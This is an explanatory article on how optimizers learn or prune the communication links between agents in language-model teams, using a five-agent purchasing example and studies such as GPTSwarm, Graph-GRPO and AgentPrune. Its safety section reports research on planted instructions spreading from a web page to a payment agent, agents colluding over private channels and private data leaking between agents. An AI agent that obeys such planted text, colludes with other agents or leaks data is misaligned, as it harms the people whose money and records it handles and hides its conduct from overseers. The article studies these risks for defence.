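# Automated topology search and edge pruning for AI agent communication graphs

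## What is an agent communication graph, and why do people restrict or optimize it?

In a language-model multi-agent system, several AI agents work on one task and pass text to each other. The system's communication graph, or topology, specifies which agents receive each agent's output. Many engineers design the graph by hand, but a growing number of methods use an optimizer, a program that tries different graphs, scores the results on a benchmark and keeps the links that help. Others restrict the graph because a link that carries useful text can also carry a planted instruction, a private deal between two agents, or somebody's medical record.

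### Agents, edges and execution order

*Graphs Meet AI Agents* (Bei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a model that perceives its environment and makes its own decisions to pursue a goal. A language-model agent also has memory and can call outside tools. In practice, it is a language model that receives messages and writes an output, guided by a role prompt (a standing instruction such as "you are the reviewer"). Several agents can run on the same model and differ only in their roles.

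A company might use five agents to buy equipment. A web researcher looks up products and prices, and a summarizer condenses the findings. A coder writes a script to compare total costs. A reviewer checks the work, and a payment agent can move money.

Each agent is a node of the graph. Each directed link, or edge, delivers one agent's output to another, so an edge from a researcher agent to a summarizer agent means that the summarizer reads the researcher's text, but not the reverse. The graph is usually stored as an adjacency matrix, a square table of zeros and ones. In *MOC* (2026), a 1 in row i and column j means that information flows from agent i to agent j, so column j shows every agent whose output agent j reads, known as agent j's in-neighbours. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) swaps the rows and columns.

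Within one round the agents usually run in sequence, which rules out loops. If the coder waited for the reviewer while the reviewer waited for the coder, neither would start. *ATOM* (2026) requires a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a directed graph without loops, to avoid this kind of deadlock. Every DAG has at least one topological order, in which each agent runs only after all the agents it reads. A natural order for the purchasing team is researcher, summarizer, coder, reviewer, payment agent.

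The densest DAG with that order, called the complete DAG, lets every agent send to every later one. The researcher sends to four agents, the summarizer to three, the coder to two and the reviewer to one, which makes 10 edges. The chain keeps only the 4 edges between consecutive agents.

| Agent | Reads, in the complete DAG | Reads, in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Web researcher | nobody | nobody |
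| Summarizer | researcher | researcher |
| Coder | researcher, summarizer | summarizer |
| Reviewer | researcher, summarizer, coder | coder |
| Payment agent | all four others | reviewer |

With n agents the complete DAG has n(n−1)/2 edges and the chain has n−1.

Many systems run for more than one round, so *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) separates spatial edges, which link agents within a round, from temporal edges, which carry an output from one round into the next. Only the spatial edges have to form a DAG. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that an agent can read from its own round only what its predecessors have already produced, while temporal edges pass on dialogue history. A temporal edge can therefore point backwards in the order. For example, the reviewer's objections from round one can reach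 the coder in round two.

In the general procedure that Zhang and colleagues set out, the system starts each round by checking whether it should stop, for instance because the agents already agree. Otherwise it works through the agents in topological order. For each one, it collects the messages that arrive over temporal and spatial edges, adds them to the task, the agent's role and its stored state, and has the model write a response. At the end of the round it combines the responses into an answer, by majority vote or through an agent that summarizes everyone's output. It can also let one designated agent decide, or take the output of whichever agent runs last, as Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. In the purchasing team, the summarizer works midway down the line, and the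 last agent is the one with the money, so its output is an action as well as an answer.

### What an edge costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. Each edge adds the sender's output to the receiver's prompt. If the task description and role prompt total q tokens per agent, and each agent writes m tokens, one round with n agents and E spatial edges needs roughly nq + Em input tokens.

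If q is 200 and m is 500, the chain needs 5 × 200 + 4 × 500 = 3,000 input tokens and the complete DAG needs 6,000. More rounds widen the gap. If the team runs the complete DAG three times, and every agent also reads what the other four wrote in the previous round, there are 30 deliveries over spatial edges and 40 over temporal ones, for a total of 38,000 input tokens. Three rounds of the chain without temporal edges use 9,000.

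Measurements show a similar spread. With three GPT-3.5 agents on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions, Zhang and colleagues found that various communication schemes used between 2 and 11.8 times as many tokens as a simple chain. The formula above is only an approximation. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that removing an edge changes later prompts and messages, so token use may not fall with every edge removed. For example, a coder that never sees the summary may write a longer, more confused script, which the reviewer then has to read.

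### Accuracy at lower cost

Designers optimize a graph to use fewer tokens while maintaining or improving accuracy. *GoAgent* (2026), for example, reports that its design, which filters out needless links between groups of agents, uses 17% fewer tokens than the strongest competing method.

A sparser graph can also be more accurate, even though each removed link deprives an agent of information. Shen and colleagues tested how links spread both wrong and right answers, using six GPT-3.5 agents on MMLU. They took 500 questions that the team answered correctly, forced one agent to give a wrong answer, and measured how often the team's final answer flipped. The effect was largest in the fully connected graph and up to 19% smaller in a chain. They then took 500 questions that the team got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. The final answer flipped 10.5% more often in the fully connected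 graph than in the chain. Accuracy was highest at a density between these two. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and stronger models may be harder to persuade out of a correct answer, so the best density may be different for them.

Cutting too many connections has its own typical failures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, analysed 851 records of multi-agent runs with already labelled failures. In layered pipelines, where text only moves forward, agents withheld or ignored information more often than expected if structure made no difference, and facts known early on were lost before the later stages. The association held in further runs that used the same software framework for every structure, so differences between frameworks do not seem to explain it.

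A designer looking for the right links has many graphs to choose from. With its order fixed, the purchasing team has 10 possible spatial edges and therefore 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible graphs. Ten agents in a fixed order have 45 possible edges and about 35 trillion graphs, and scoring each graph means running the whole team through a set of tasks. This is why people automate the search. GPTSwarm learns from task scores which edges to use, while AgentPrune, by Zhang and colleagues, starts from a given graph and cuts edges to save tokens.

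Learned communication graphs predate language-model agents. They were used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward. In *Scaling Up Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Systems*, Sun, Shen and How (2020) trained a sparse graph so that each agent attended only to the others that mattered most. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) reviews twelve methods from that field, including GA-Comm, which removes edges entirely, and MAGIC, which can sample a new adjacency matrix between rounds of messages.

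Designers can give the optimizer a simple goal, such as choosing the graph G that maximizes U(G) − λC(G), where U is the utility (usually the share of benchmark tasks solved), C is the number of tokens used, and λ sets how much each token counts. For example, the scheduler in *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) begins with a graph in which every agent can send to every other, then learns the links under an objective that balances the final task score against token use. Such a formula has no term that distinguishes an edge to a payment agent from any other edge.

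### Limiting contagion, collusion and leakage

People who restrict a graph for safety first consider what agents could pass along an edge. The web researcher reads pages that anyone on the internet can write. If one of those pages contains an instruction to pay a certain account, and the researcher repeats it, every agent downstream may read it too.

Zhou and colleagues call an agent "infected" when an attacker has misled it through messages without controlling it directly. Infected agents keep spreading the harmful content even after the attacker's own links are cut. In the team's experiments, a defence that treated only the attackers was less effective than one that also treated the infected agents. After three rounds, its attack success rate was 11% higher for poisoned memory and 30% higher for malicious tools. This favours cutting dangerous links before the system runs, since cutting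 them during the run may be too late.

Collusion is a separate concern because it doesn't require an outside attacker. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents in a cooperative team a private channel and compared their behaviour with a control in which everyone shared one public channel. With ordinary instructions that did not hint they should favour themselves, the pair came out further ahead of their teammates than in the control in 11 of 19 models. That count alone is weak evidence, since about half of the models would show such a gain by chance. When the pair were told to maximize their joint reward, the number rose to 15. The paper acknowledges that a private channel gives two agents more room to communicate as well as secrecy, and that the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. The results are fairly good evidence for the narrower claim that a private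 link is useful to agents that already have a reason to collude.

The evidence on leakage bears most directly on the shape of the graph. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a synthetic document full of personal details and had another try to extract them over up to ten rounds of teamwork. With five agents running Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker recovered 29.0% of the details in the complete graph and 16.0% in the chain. Distance had a larger effect. In a chain of six agents, with the document held by an agent at one end, the attacker recovered 21.8% from the adjacent position and 1.3% from the opposite end. With GPT-4o, the complete graph leaked only slightly more than the chain (3.7% against 3.2%), and with GPT-4o-mini it leaked less (4.7% against 5.3%). The graph's shape therefore matters much more for a model that leaks readily than for one that leaks little.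 All links in these experiments ran in both directions, which a DAG would not allow within a round.

A safety restriction forbids certain agents from exchanging information, but fewer links are not always safer. Nakamura and colleagues recommend, among other measures against collusion, preserving the paths over which agents can check each other. For example, a reviewer can notice that the summarizer has distorted the researcher's findings if it reads the raw findings, which it never sees in the chain.

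### Keep, erode or reintroduce

People with either motive remove links, but they rank the links differently. The designer of the purchasing team considers how much each edge adds to the score relative to the tokens it uses, while the safety-minded colleague considers what harm could come through it. These rankings can conflict, as with the edge from the web researcher to the payment agent. That edge could deliver a supplier's bank details exactly as published, where a summary might garble a digit, and so may well raise the share of orders that go through. But it could also carry a planted instruction directly to the payment agent.

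The central question is what happens to a channel like this one when the optimizer receives only task scores and token counts. No experiment seems to test this directly, so an answer has to combine an analysis of the objectives with indirect evidence. Three outcomes are possible, each named for what happens to the channel, not to the rule against it.

The optimizer starts from the complete DAG, which has 10 edges. It may keep the edge from the researcher to the payment agent because orders fail more often without it.

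The optimizer may close the channel as a side effect of saving tokens. The payment agent does just as well with the reviewer's text alone, so the optimizer makes the direct edge less and less likely or deletes it. The channel could open again if the tasks or the price of tokens changed.

An optimizer that is free to add links may instead restore the edge an engineer removed, if that improves the score. It could also restore the connection indirectly, by reopening a route through the coder that the engineer had closed too. Whether this detour breaks the rule depends on reachability, meaning whether information can get from one agent to another along any path.

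## How does an optimizer learn from task scores which agents should talk?

Many communication graphs are learned with a method from *GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The optimizer gives each possible edge a probability and samples a few graphs. It runs the whole team with each graph, then raises the probability of the edge choices in graphs that scored well. It doesn't use the content of the messages or what each agent does.

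### One probability per edge

In GPTSwarm, a node is a single operation, such as a language model call or a web search, and an agent can contain several nodes. The links inside each agent stay fixed. The candidate edges are the possible links between nodes of different agents, except links out of the final node, which collects the answers. Six agents with one node each have 36 candidate edges, made up of 30 directed links between agents and 6 links into the final node.

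That already allows too many graphs to test one by one, and the optimizer can't improve a graph by small adjustments, because an edge is either present or absent. Zhuge and colleagues therefore adjust probabilities. Candidate edge i gets a probability pᵢ, and the optimizer looks for the set of probabilities p that maximizes

J(p) = E[u(G)],

the expected utility u of a graph G sampled with those probabilities.

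To sample a graph, the program starts from the fixed links and goes through the list of candidate edges in order. It skips any edge that would close a loop with the links already in the graph, and adds any other edge i with probability pᵢ. The order of the list can therefore affect how often an edge appears. For example, the list might contain the edge from the coder to the reviewer, then the edge from the reviewer to the coder, both with probability 0.5. The first appears in half of the graphs. The second can appear only when the first is absent, so it appears in a quarter of them.

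*Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that every edge in GPTSwarm's released code starts with a probability of 0.5. The trained system still samples its edges when it answers new questions, so training produces a distribution over graphs, and low-probability edges sometimes appear. To compare GPTSwarm with methods that begin from a given graph, the paper changed the starting probabilities to about 0.9 for edges in that graph and 0.1 for all others. An edge missing from the given graph can then still appear, and good scores can make it more likely.

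### From a score to an update

The optimizer needs to know in which direction to change each probability. The expected utility is a sum over all graphs, J = Σ P(G)u(G), where P(G) is the probability of sampling G. Only P(G) depends on the edge probabilities. Since ∇P(G) = P(G)∇log P(G), the gradient is

∇J = Σ P(G)u(G)∇log P(G) = E[u(G)∇log P(G)].

The last expression is an average over sampled graphs, so the optimizer can estimate it by sampling M graphs and running the team with each:

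∇J ≈ (1/M) Σₘ u(Gₘ)∇log P(Gₘ).

An optimizer can learn from task scores using REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It needs only the scores, which suits language-model teams because the text that agents pass to each other isn't differentiable.

To keep each probability between 0 and 1, the program stores an unrestricted number zᵢ, called a logit, and computes pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ)). A sampled graph has a probability equal to the product of pᵢ for each edge that the sampler added and 1 − pᵢ for each edge that it considered and left out. The derivative of the logarithm of that product with respect to zᵢ is simply xᵢ − pᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent. The update is therefore

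zᵢ ← zᵢ + α · (1/M) Σₘ u(Gₘ)(xᵢₘ − pᵢ),

where α is the learning rate. An edge that the sampler skipped to avoid a loop gets no update from that graph.

For example, suppose the purchasing team runs as a chain and the optimizer considers two extra edges, one from the researcher to the payment agent and one from the summarizer to the reviewer. Both edges start with a probability of 0.5. The optimizer samples four graphs, and the team processes an order with each. A graph scores 1 if the order goes through.

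| Sampled graph | Researcher → payment agent | Summarizer → reviewer | Score | Push on first edge | Push on second edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | present | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | present | absent | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | absent | present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | absent | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | | +0.25 | 0 |

With a learning rate of 0.4, the first edge's logit rises from 0 to 0.1 and its probability from 0.500 to 0.525. The second edge's probability stays at 0.500. GPTSwarm uses Adam, a variant of gradient ascent that rescales each step, so its step sizes would differ.

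The second edge made no difference to the outcome, and nothing in the objective lowered its probability. GPTSwarm's experiments optimized only the task score, with no penalty for token use, so a useless edge stays near its starting probability except for random drift. If that probability is 0.5, the edge is open in about half of the runs. A dangerous edge also stays near its starting probability if it doesn't affect the score and none of the training tasks contains an attack.

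### What the learned links gained

Zhuge and colleagues tested the method on MMLU with seven GPT-4-Turbo agents, whose roles they drew at random from a list that included botanist, sommelier and cybersecurity expert. Over five training runs, the optimized team scored 2.1 points (plus or minus 1.1) above a single agent, or about three more correct answers on the 153 test questions. The optimized team had more agents as well as learned links, so the comparison can't show how much seven agents with random links would have gained. In a separate test that included hostile agents, the optimized team did no better than one agent. Zhuge and colleagues attribute this to the helpful agents all having the same prompt.

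A second experiment used 20 five-by-five crosswords. The team had three agents, each using a known reasoning method. A Tree of Thoughts agent explored several partial solutions at once, a Reflexion agent revised its solution after criticism, and a Chain of Thought agent worked step by step. The optimizer could link the operations of one agent to those of another, so it could in effect build a new algorithm from parts of all three. Every candidate edge started with a probability of 0.1. In each of ten rounds, the optimizer sampled 20 graphs and ran each on one puzzle with GPT-3.5-Turbo, for a total of 200 runs. The probabilities moved erratically for the first six rounds and almost steadily after that.

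The share of correct words rose from 0.465 with the starting probabilities to 0.575 with the learned ones. Without links between them, the three agents reached only 0.320, even when the best of their three answers counted for each puzzle. Because extra links also add computation, the team ran a control that gave every edge a probability of 0.125 and so had about 33 edges per graph, as many as the learned version. The control scored 0.510.

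The paper concludes that something beyond the number of edges explains the improvement. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The learned graphs beat the control by 0.065, and the reported standard errors (0.028 for the learned graphs and 0.055 for the control) imply a standard error of about 0.062 for that difference. The optimizer also trained on the same 20 puzzles used for the final score. More encouragingly, edge probabilities learned with GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.800 when GPT-4-Turbo ran the agents, against 0.668 for Tree of Thoughts alone with GPT-4-Turbo. This suggests that a designer could train the edges with a cheaper model and use them with a better one, although the researchers tested only one learned distribution this way, to save money.

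### Easy questions and lucky edges

REINFORCE gives every edge in a graph the same team score, so an easy question can change an edge's probability even when the edge had no effect on the outcome. Suppose the purchasing team gets an order so simple that it goes through with any graph. If three of the four sampled graphs contain the edge from the researcher to the payment agent, the pushes on that edge are +0.5 three times and −0.5 once, for an average of +0.25. The edge received the same average push in the table, where it did decide the outcome. When an edge has a probability of 0.5, four samples split evenly only three times in eight, so an easy question changes the edge's probability the other five times.

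Hard questions can be just as uninformative. If every graph fails and a failure scores 0, the four runs produce an update of zero.

*HieraMAS* (2026) argues formally that updating edges one by one leaves an irreducible error once the agents are good at their jobs, because useless edges keep appearing in successful graphs and get credit for the success. It instead scores complete graphs from a list prepared in advance. "Irreducible" seems too strong for GPTSwarm's update, which also lowers an edge's probability when the team succeeds without it. When the team succeeds, an edge with probability p is pushed up in proportion to 1 − p if it was present and down in proportion to p if it was absent, so for an edge that makes no difference, the two effects cancel on average. The remaining error is noise, which more samples reduce. But each sample requires running the whole team, and GPTSwarm's hostile-agent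 tests on MMLU trained on only 800 samples (200 rounds of four graphs), so in practice a useless edge favored by chance may keep its advantage.

A mathematical result about a related problem supports this reading. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) studied teams whose agents are being trained. They proved that giving every agent the shared reward produces the right gradient on average, but a noisy one, because each agent's update also reflects random variation in the other agents' outputs. Subtracting a baseline that ignores the agent's own output leaves the average gradient of the whole system unchanged, so it can help only by reducing the noise. In their training runs with nine agents, teams trained with a signal of this kind learned faster than teams trained with the shared reward and tolerated twice the learning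 rate.

In GPTSwarm's crossword experiment, Zhuge and colleagues subtracted a constant baseline of 0.4 from every score, so a complete solution counted as 0.6 and an empty one as −0.4. *The Society of HiveMind* (2025), which trained a similar swarm, reports faster convergence and better results after adding a learned baseline. A single constant can't suit every question, though. If every graph solves a puzzle, each still scores 0.6, and chance imbalances between the sampled graphs still change the edge probabilities.

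### Comparing graphs on the same question

*Graph-GRPO* (Cang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes the baseline separately for each question. It adapts group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced for training language models on mathematics. GRPO samples several answers to one question and scores each relative to the others, and Graph-GRPO does the same with communication graphs.

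For each question, a neural network reads the agents' role descriptions and the question itself and outputs a probability for each edge. The agents have a fixed order and edges can only point forwards, so no loops can form. The optimizer then samples 16 graphs and runs the team on the same question with each. For the edge from agent i to agent j it computes a success rate:

Sᵢⱼ = (successful graphs that contain the edge) / (all graphs that contain the edge).

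It then compares this rate with those of the other edges in the group:

Aᵢⱼ = (Sᵢⱼ − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the success rates of all the edges that appeared. The update raises the probability of an edge with positive A, called its advantage, and lowers that of an edge with negative A. A penalty keeps the network from moving too far from its starting point. After training, the system keeps every edge whose probability is above 0.5.

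On an easy question, every graph succeeds, so every edge has a success rate of 1 and an advantage of 0, and the optimizer makes no update. It also makes no update when every graph fails. This solves the problem with the simple order, which reinforced an edge that was in a successful graph by chance as strongly as one that helped.

In the table of four sampled graphs, the edge from the researcher to the payment agent appears in two graphs and both succeed, so its success rate is 1. The edge from the summarizer to the reviewer appears in one success and one failure, so its rate is 0.5. The mean of the two rates is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. REINFORCE left the second edge's probability unchanged because the edge made no difference, but Graph-GRPO lowers it because the first edge did better. The same calculation can lower the probability of an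 edge that helps a little when the other edges help more.

This may be one reason why Graph-GRPO's graphs are sparse. Cang and colleagues report that it uses about as many tokens as pruning methods, though its objective does not penalize token use. For the same reason, Graph-GRPO would tend to close a risky edge that adds nothing to the score if other edges proved useful, whereas GPTSwarm would leave that edge's probability near one half. Neither method would close the edge from the researcher to the payment agent if that edge were among the most useful.

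The success rates remain rough estimates. If an edge appears in eight of the 16 graphs and the team succeeds half the time, the standard error of its success rate is about 18 percentage points. Dividing by σ gives every group with any variation the same overall weight, so a single accidental failure among 16 graphs can affect the edges about as much as a clear pattern. The method therefore depends on averaging over many questions.

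With teams of four to six GPT-3.5-Turbo agents, Graph-GRPO averaged 92.45% over six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The strongest competitor, EIB-Learner by Shen and colleagues (2025), averaged 91.38%. The largest gap was 2.1 points, on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Cang and colleagues copied the competitors' scores from the EIB-Learner paper and don't report how much scores varied between runs, so the average lead of about one point may come from differences in set-up or from chance.

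Their internal comparison is more informative because the same team ran both versions. When they gave every edge in a graph the same advantage, based on the graph's own result, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, and the average dropped from 92.49% to 90.67%. This is reasonable evidence that scoring edges separately helps, though these figures also lack a measure of variation.

### The choice of training tasks

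Even a precise method can only learn from the tasks it is given. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Huchen Yang and colleagues, tested how much the choice of tasks matters. Their main experiments used six GPT-4.1-nano agents, trained the edges with REINFORCE, and ran the team 20 times on randomly chosen tasks.

Training on random tasks barely changed the accuracy of a cooperative team on MMLU, which averaged 79.64% without training and 79.69% with it. A variant in which half of the agents tried to mislead the others left more room for improvement, and training raised its average from 75.68% to 76.87%. But individual training runs ended between 68.62% and 82.35%, so an unlucky selection of tasks could leave the team worse off than no training. Some of this spread is unrelated to the tasks, since the untrained team's accuracy also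 varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points compared with 3.7 after random training.

Adding random tasks to the training didn't reliably improve accuracy. With roughly eight times as many training tokens, average accuracy in the same MMLU test reached only 77.35%. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, average accuracy was slightly lower with a larger training budget (92.64%) than with a smaller one (92.90%). In a team of 20 agents, training on random tasks reduced average accuracy on MMLU from 79.55% to 78.43%, though that comparison used seven untrained and five trained runs.

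A learned graph therefore depends partly on which tasks happened to be sampled. If none of the purchasing team's training orders includes bank details that the summarizer garbles, the optimizer gives the edge from the researcher to the payment agent no credit for delivering them intact. If several do, that edge may become one of the most valuable in the graph. A safety reviewer who approves one learned graph can't assume that another training run would close the same channels.

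Yang and colleagues try to find the tasks from which the optimizer can learn the most. They start with 1,000 random tasks and convert the text of each into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar tasks are near each other. They pick 50 tasks spread widely across the set and estimate each one's information gain, meaning how much the task would change the optimizer's estimates about the edges.

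To do this they draw six random settings of the logits and run the team on the task once with each. A technique called ensemble Kalman inversion then moves all six settings in the direction that seems to improve the score:

z′ = z + C_zl(C_ll + Γ)⁻¹(l* − l).

Here l is the score that a setting achieved and l* is the target score. C_zl is the covariance between logits and scores across the six settings, C_ll is the variance of the scores, and Γ is an allowance for noise. The further the six settings shift as a group, the more informative the task. If all six get the same score, C_zl is zero, so the settings don't shift and the task has no value for training. Graph-GRPO ignores a question on which every graph succeeds for much the same reason, but it has to run all 16 graphs first.

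The rankings look sensible. In one pool, the most informative task was a legal question about who carries the burden of persuasion when a senator challenges an age limit for candidates. A question about the direction of vibrations in a transverse wave, which only requires knowing a definition, had an information gain of zero.

To save money, a statistical model predicts the value of tasks the team hasn't tried, so only 25 of the 50 MMLU tasks need testing. Testing each under six settings takes 150 runs. The graph is then trained on the ten best tasks, using each twice. Finding the tasks costs far more than training on them, and the gap grows with the size of the team. The figures below are for MMLU with some hostile agents.

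| Agents | Tokens for selecting tasks | Tokens for training | Accuracy, random tasks | Accuracy, selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 million | 0.12 million | 76.87% | 78.32% |
| 10 | 2.80 million | 0.20 million | 77.27% | 78.13% |
| 20 | 13.00 million | 0.60 million | 78.43% | 80.91% |

For six agents, the total is 0.92 million tokens, and training on random tasks with a comparable total still scored about a point lower. But many of the differences could be due to chance. In the paper's tests, the improvement in average accuracy over training on random tasks was statistically significant on GSM8K with hostile agents and on InterCode-SQL, a benchmark of database tasks. On InterCode-SQL, the share of tasks solved within five steps rose from 51.45% to 57.27%. None of the gains in fully cooperative teams was significant.

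The evidence is stronger that careful task selection prevents bad outcomes. In the six-agent MMLU test with hostile agents, the worst quarter of runs averaged 76.25% with selected tasks and 72.00% with random ones, a significant difference. The selection method seems to matter less than selecting at all. Choosing tasks instead by how sensitive the results are to each edge reached 78.59% with the same selection overhead, and the difference between the two methods could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues also leave open how large a training budget has to be before selection is worth the overhead.

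Their method assumes one set of edge probabilities can work for the whole pool of tasks. If groups of tasks need different graphs, they suggest selecting tasks and training a separate graph for each group.

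## How does pruning decide which links to drop, and what does it save?

GPTSwarm's objective doesn't count tokens, so keeping a link that does nothing carries no penalty. Zhang and colleagues designed AgentPrune to find and delete such links. They released it in October 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. AgentPrune starts from a team whose links an engineer has already chosen. It scores those links during a short training phase, deletes the lowest-scoring ones in a single step, and runs the team on the smaller graph afterward.

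### Redundant links

A graph G contains communication redundancy, in Zhang and colleagues' definition, if it has a subgraph G′ with the same agents, fewer edges, and

φ(G′) ≥ φ(G),

where φ is the utility. The redundant edges are those missing from G′. (The printed definition lets G′ equal G, which would make every graph redundant, so "fewer edges" has to be read into it.) The aim is to remove as many edges as possible while the utility changes by no more than a small tolerance ε.

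Whether a link is redundant depends on which other links remain. Suppose the payment agent in the purchasing team gets the supplier's bank details from both the researcher and the summarizer. Either link can be dropped if the other stays, but dropping both would leave the payment agent without the details.

To show that redundancy is common, Zhang and colleagues deleted links at random from teams of four GPT-3.5 agents that answered MMLU questions. They tested a fully connected graph within each round and a debate format in which every agent reads all the answers from the previous round. Deleting 10 to 30% of the links raised accuracy by up to 2.83 points.

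If deleting arbitrary links can improve a team's performance, as in this result, an improvement after learned pruning doesn't show that the program found the right links. A fair test compares learned pruning with random deletion of the same number of links.

Zhang and colleagues compared AgentPrune with random deletion using five GPT-4 agents, three starting graphs and six benchmarks, with half of the links removed. Random deletion lowered accuracy in 17 of the 18 combinations of graph and benchmark, by 2.6 points on average across all 18. AgentPrune did better than random deletion in 17 of the 18. This is good evidence that its scores contain information about which links matter, at least when half are removed. It doesn't show whether learning which links to drop helps much when a designer removes only a few from a dense graph.

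Graphs already selected by an optimizer seem to have fewer unnecessary links. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, published in August 2026, randomly deleted between 5 and 80% of the links in graphs designed by another program, G-Designer. Most deletions lowered accuracy on MMLU and HumanEval, and only a few left it unchanged or raised it.

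### How AgentPrune scores a link

The engineer's graph consists of two adjacency matrices, one for spatial edges and one for temporal edges. Both kinds of edges add to the number of tokens the agents read. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, three solvers and a summarizer read 7,295 tokens of messages per round, 5,036 of them from the previous round's history. Pruning both kinds of edges reduces the total to 3,425.

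AgentPrune pairs each adjacency matrix A with a mask S, a matrix of the same size that holds an adjustable number, initially 0.5, for every link. It multiplies A and S entry by entry, so a zero in A stays zero. AgentPrune can therefore delete links but can't add any. If the engineer leaves out the link from the researcher to the payment agent, pruning won't restore it, although the researcher's text may still reach the payment agent through other agents.

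For each training question, the program samples 10 graphs from the masks and runs the team with each. If the spatial edges of a sampled graph form a loop, it deletes a random link from the loop and checks again. It then updates the masks with REINFORCE, as GPTSwarm does, but with an extra term in the objective:

maximize E[φ(G)] − (‖S_spatial‖∗ + ‖S_temporal‖∗),

while keeping the masks within a set distance of the original matrices. The symbol ‖S‖∗ stands for the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

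The nuclear norm is a substitute for the rank of the matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. A mask has low rank when the agents have similar sending patterns. Zhang and colleagues wanted to minimize the rank itself, partly because earlier research had found low-rank graphs more robust to attack, but doing so is computationally intractable.

The penalty depends on more than the number of links. The table shows its value for four graphs of the purchasing team, with every link's mask value set to 1.

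| Graph | Links | Rank | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher sends to all four others | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| All four others send to the payment agent | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Chain | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Complete DAG | 10 | 4 | 5.06 |

The chain has as many links as the two hub-shaped graphs but twice the penalty. The complete DAG has two and a half times as many links as the chain, but its penalty is only 27% higher. Adding a direct link from the researcher to the payment agent raises the chain's penalty from 4 to 4.24, so this term only weakly favors removing that link. The penalty also doesn't depend on message length, so it is the same whether a link delivers an entire web page or just "yes" or "no".

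The term has a small effect on accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues left it out, average accuracy over the six benchmarks fell by about 0.4 points, whether teams started from a complete graph or a random one.

### One cut

After 5, 10 or 20 training questions, AgentPrune ranks the links by their mask values and keeps the top share. The designer sets the size of that share through the pruning ratio p, for which Zhang and colleagues used 30% or 50%. Training therefore determines only which links are dropped, so a ratio of 50% removes half of them even if all of them help.

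For long dialogues about a single task, the program can instead train in the first round or two and prune for the remaining rounds. Zhang and colleagues consider a chain too simple for the method. This makes sense because every link in a chain is the only path between two parts of the team.

AgentPrune ranks links on little evidence. It samples 10 graphs for each of 5 to 20 questions, which gives 50 to 200 runs, compared with 800 in GPTSwarm's tests with hostile agents. Its deletions are also permanent, so a useful link that does badly by chance during training is never restored. The comparison with random deletion suggests that such mistakes don't outweigh the good deletions.

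In the published examples, the surviving links fit the agents' roles. In one MMLU team of a knowledge expert, a critic, a historian, a mathematician and a psychologist, the pruned graph kept many links into the critic and many out of the knowledge expert. In another team, AgentPrune removed many links into agents that simply answered the question and kept many into the Tree of Thoughts agents, which reason more thoroughly. These single cases suggest that pruning by performance score can favour agents that combine other agents' work.

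### The arithmetic of savings

Pruning costs tokens before it saves any, because the team has to answer each training question several times. Let L be the number of message tokens that the agents read per question on the full graph, and R the tokens that don't depend on links, such as the task description and role prompts. A benchmark has Q questions. The program trains on Q′ of them with M samples each, then removes a share p of the links. The costs are:

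- without pruning: Q(L + R)
- training: MQ′(L + R)
- remaining questions: (Q − Q′)((1 − p)L + R)

Subtracting the training cost and the cost of the remaining questions from the cost without pruning gives the saving:

Δ = [pQ + (1 − p − M)Q′]L + (1 − M)Q′R.

The term with R is negative whenever M is above 1, since training repeats the fixed text and pruning never removes it.

Zhang and colleagues give an equivalent formula in an appendix. Their main text has a different formula for a single dialogue of K rounds, K′ of which are used for training, and it doesn't follow from the stage costs printed just before it. Those costs imply a saving of pK + (1 − p − M)K′ times the message tokens of one round. Both the original and the conference version print (1 + p)K − (M + p)K′ as the multiplier, which is too large by K − K′. With no training rounds and half of the links removed, the printed formula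 gives a saving of 150% of all message tokens.

For an example with the appendix formula, take the purchasing team's complete DAG with 10 edges of 300 tokens each, so that L is 3,000. Half of the edges go after 10 training questions with 4 samples each, and there are 1,000 questions in all. Leaving out the fixed text for now:

| | Calculation | Message tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without pruning | 1,000 × 3,000 | 3,000,000 |
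| Training | 4 × 10 × 3,000 | 120,000 |
| Remaining questions | 990 × 1,500 | 1,485,000 |
| Total with pruning | | 1,605,000 |
| Saving | | 1,395,000 (46.5%) |

If each of the five agents also reads 200 tokens of task and role text per question, the saving falls to 34%.

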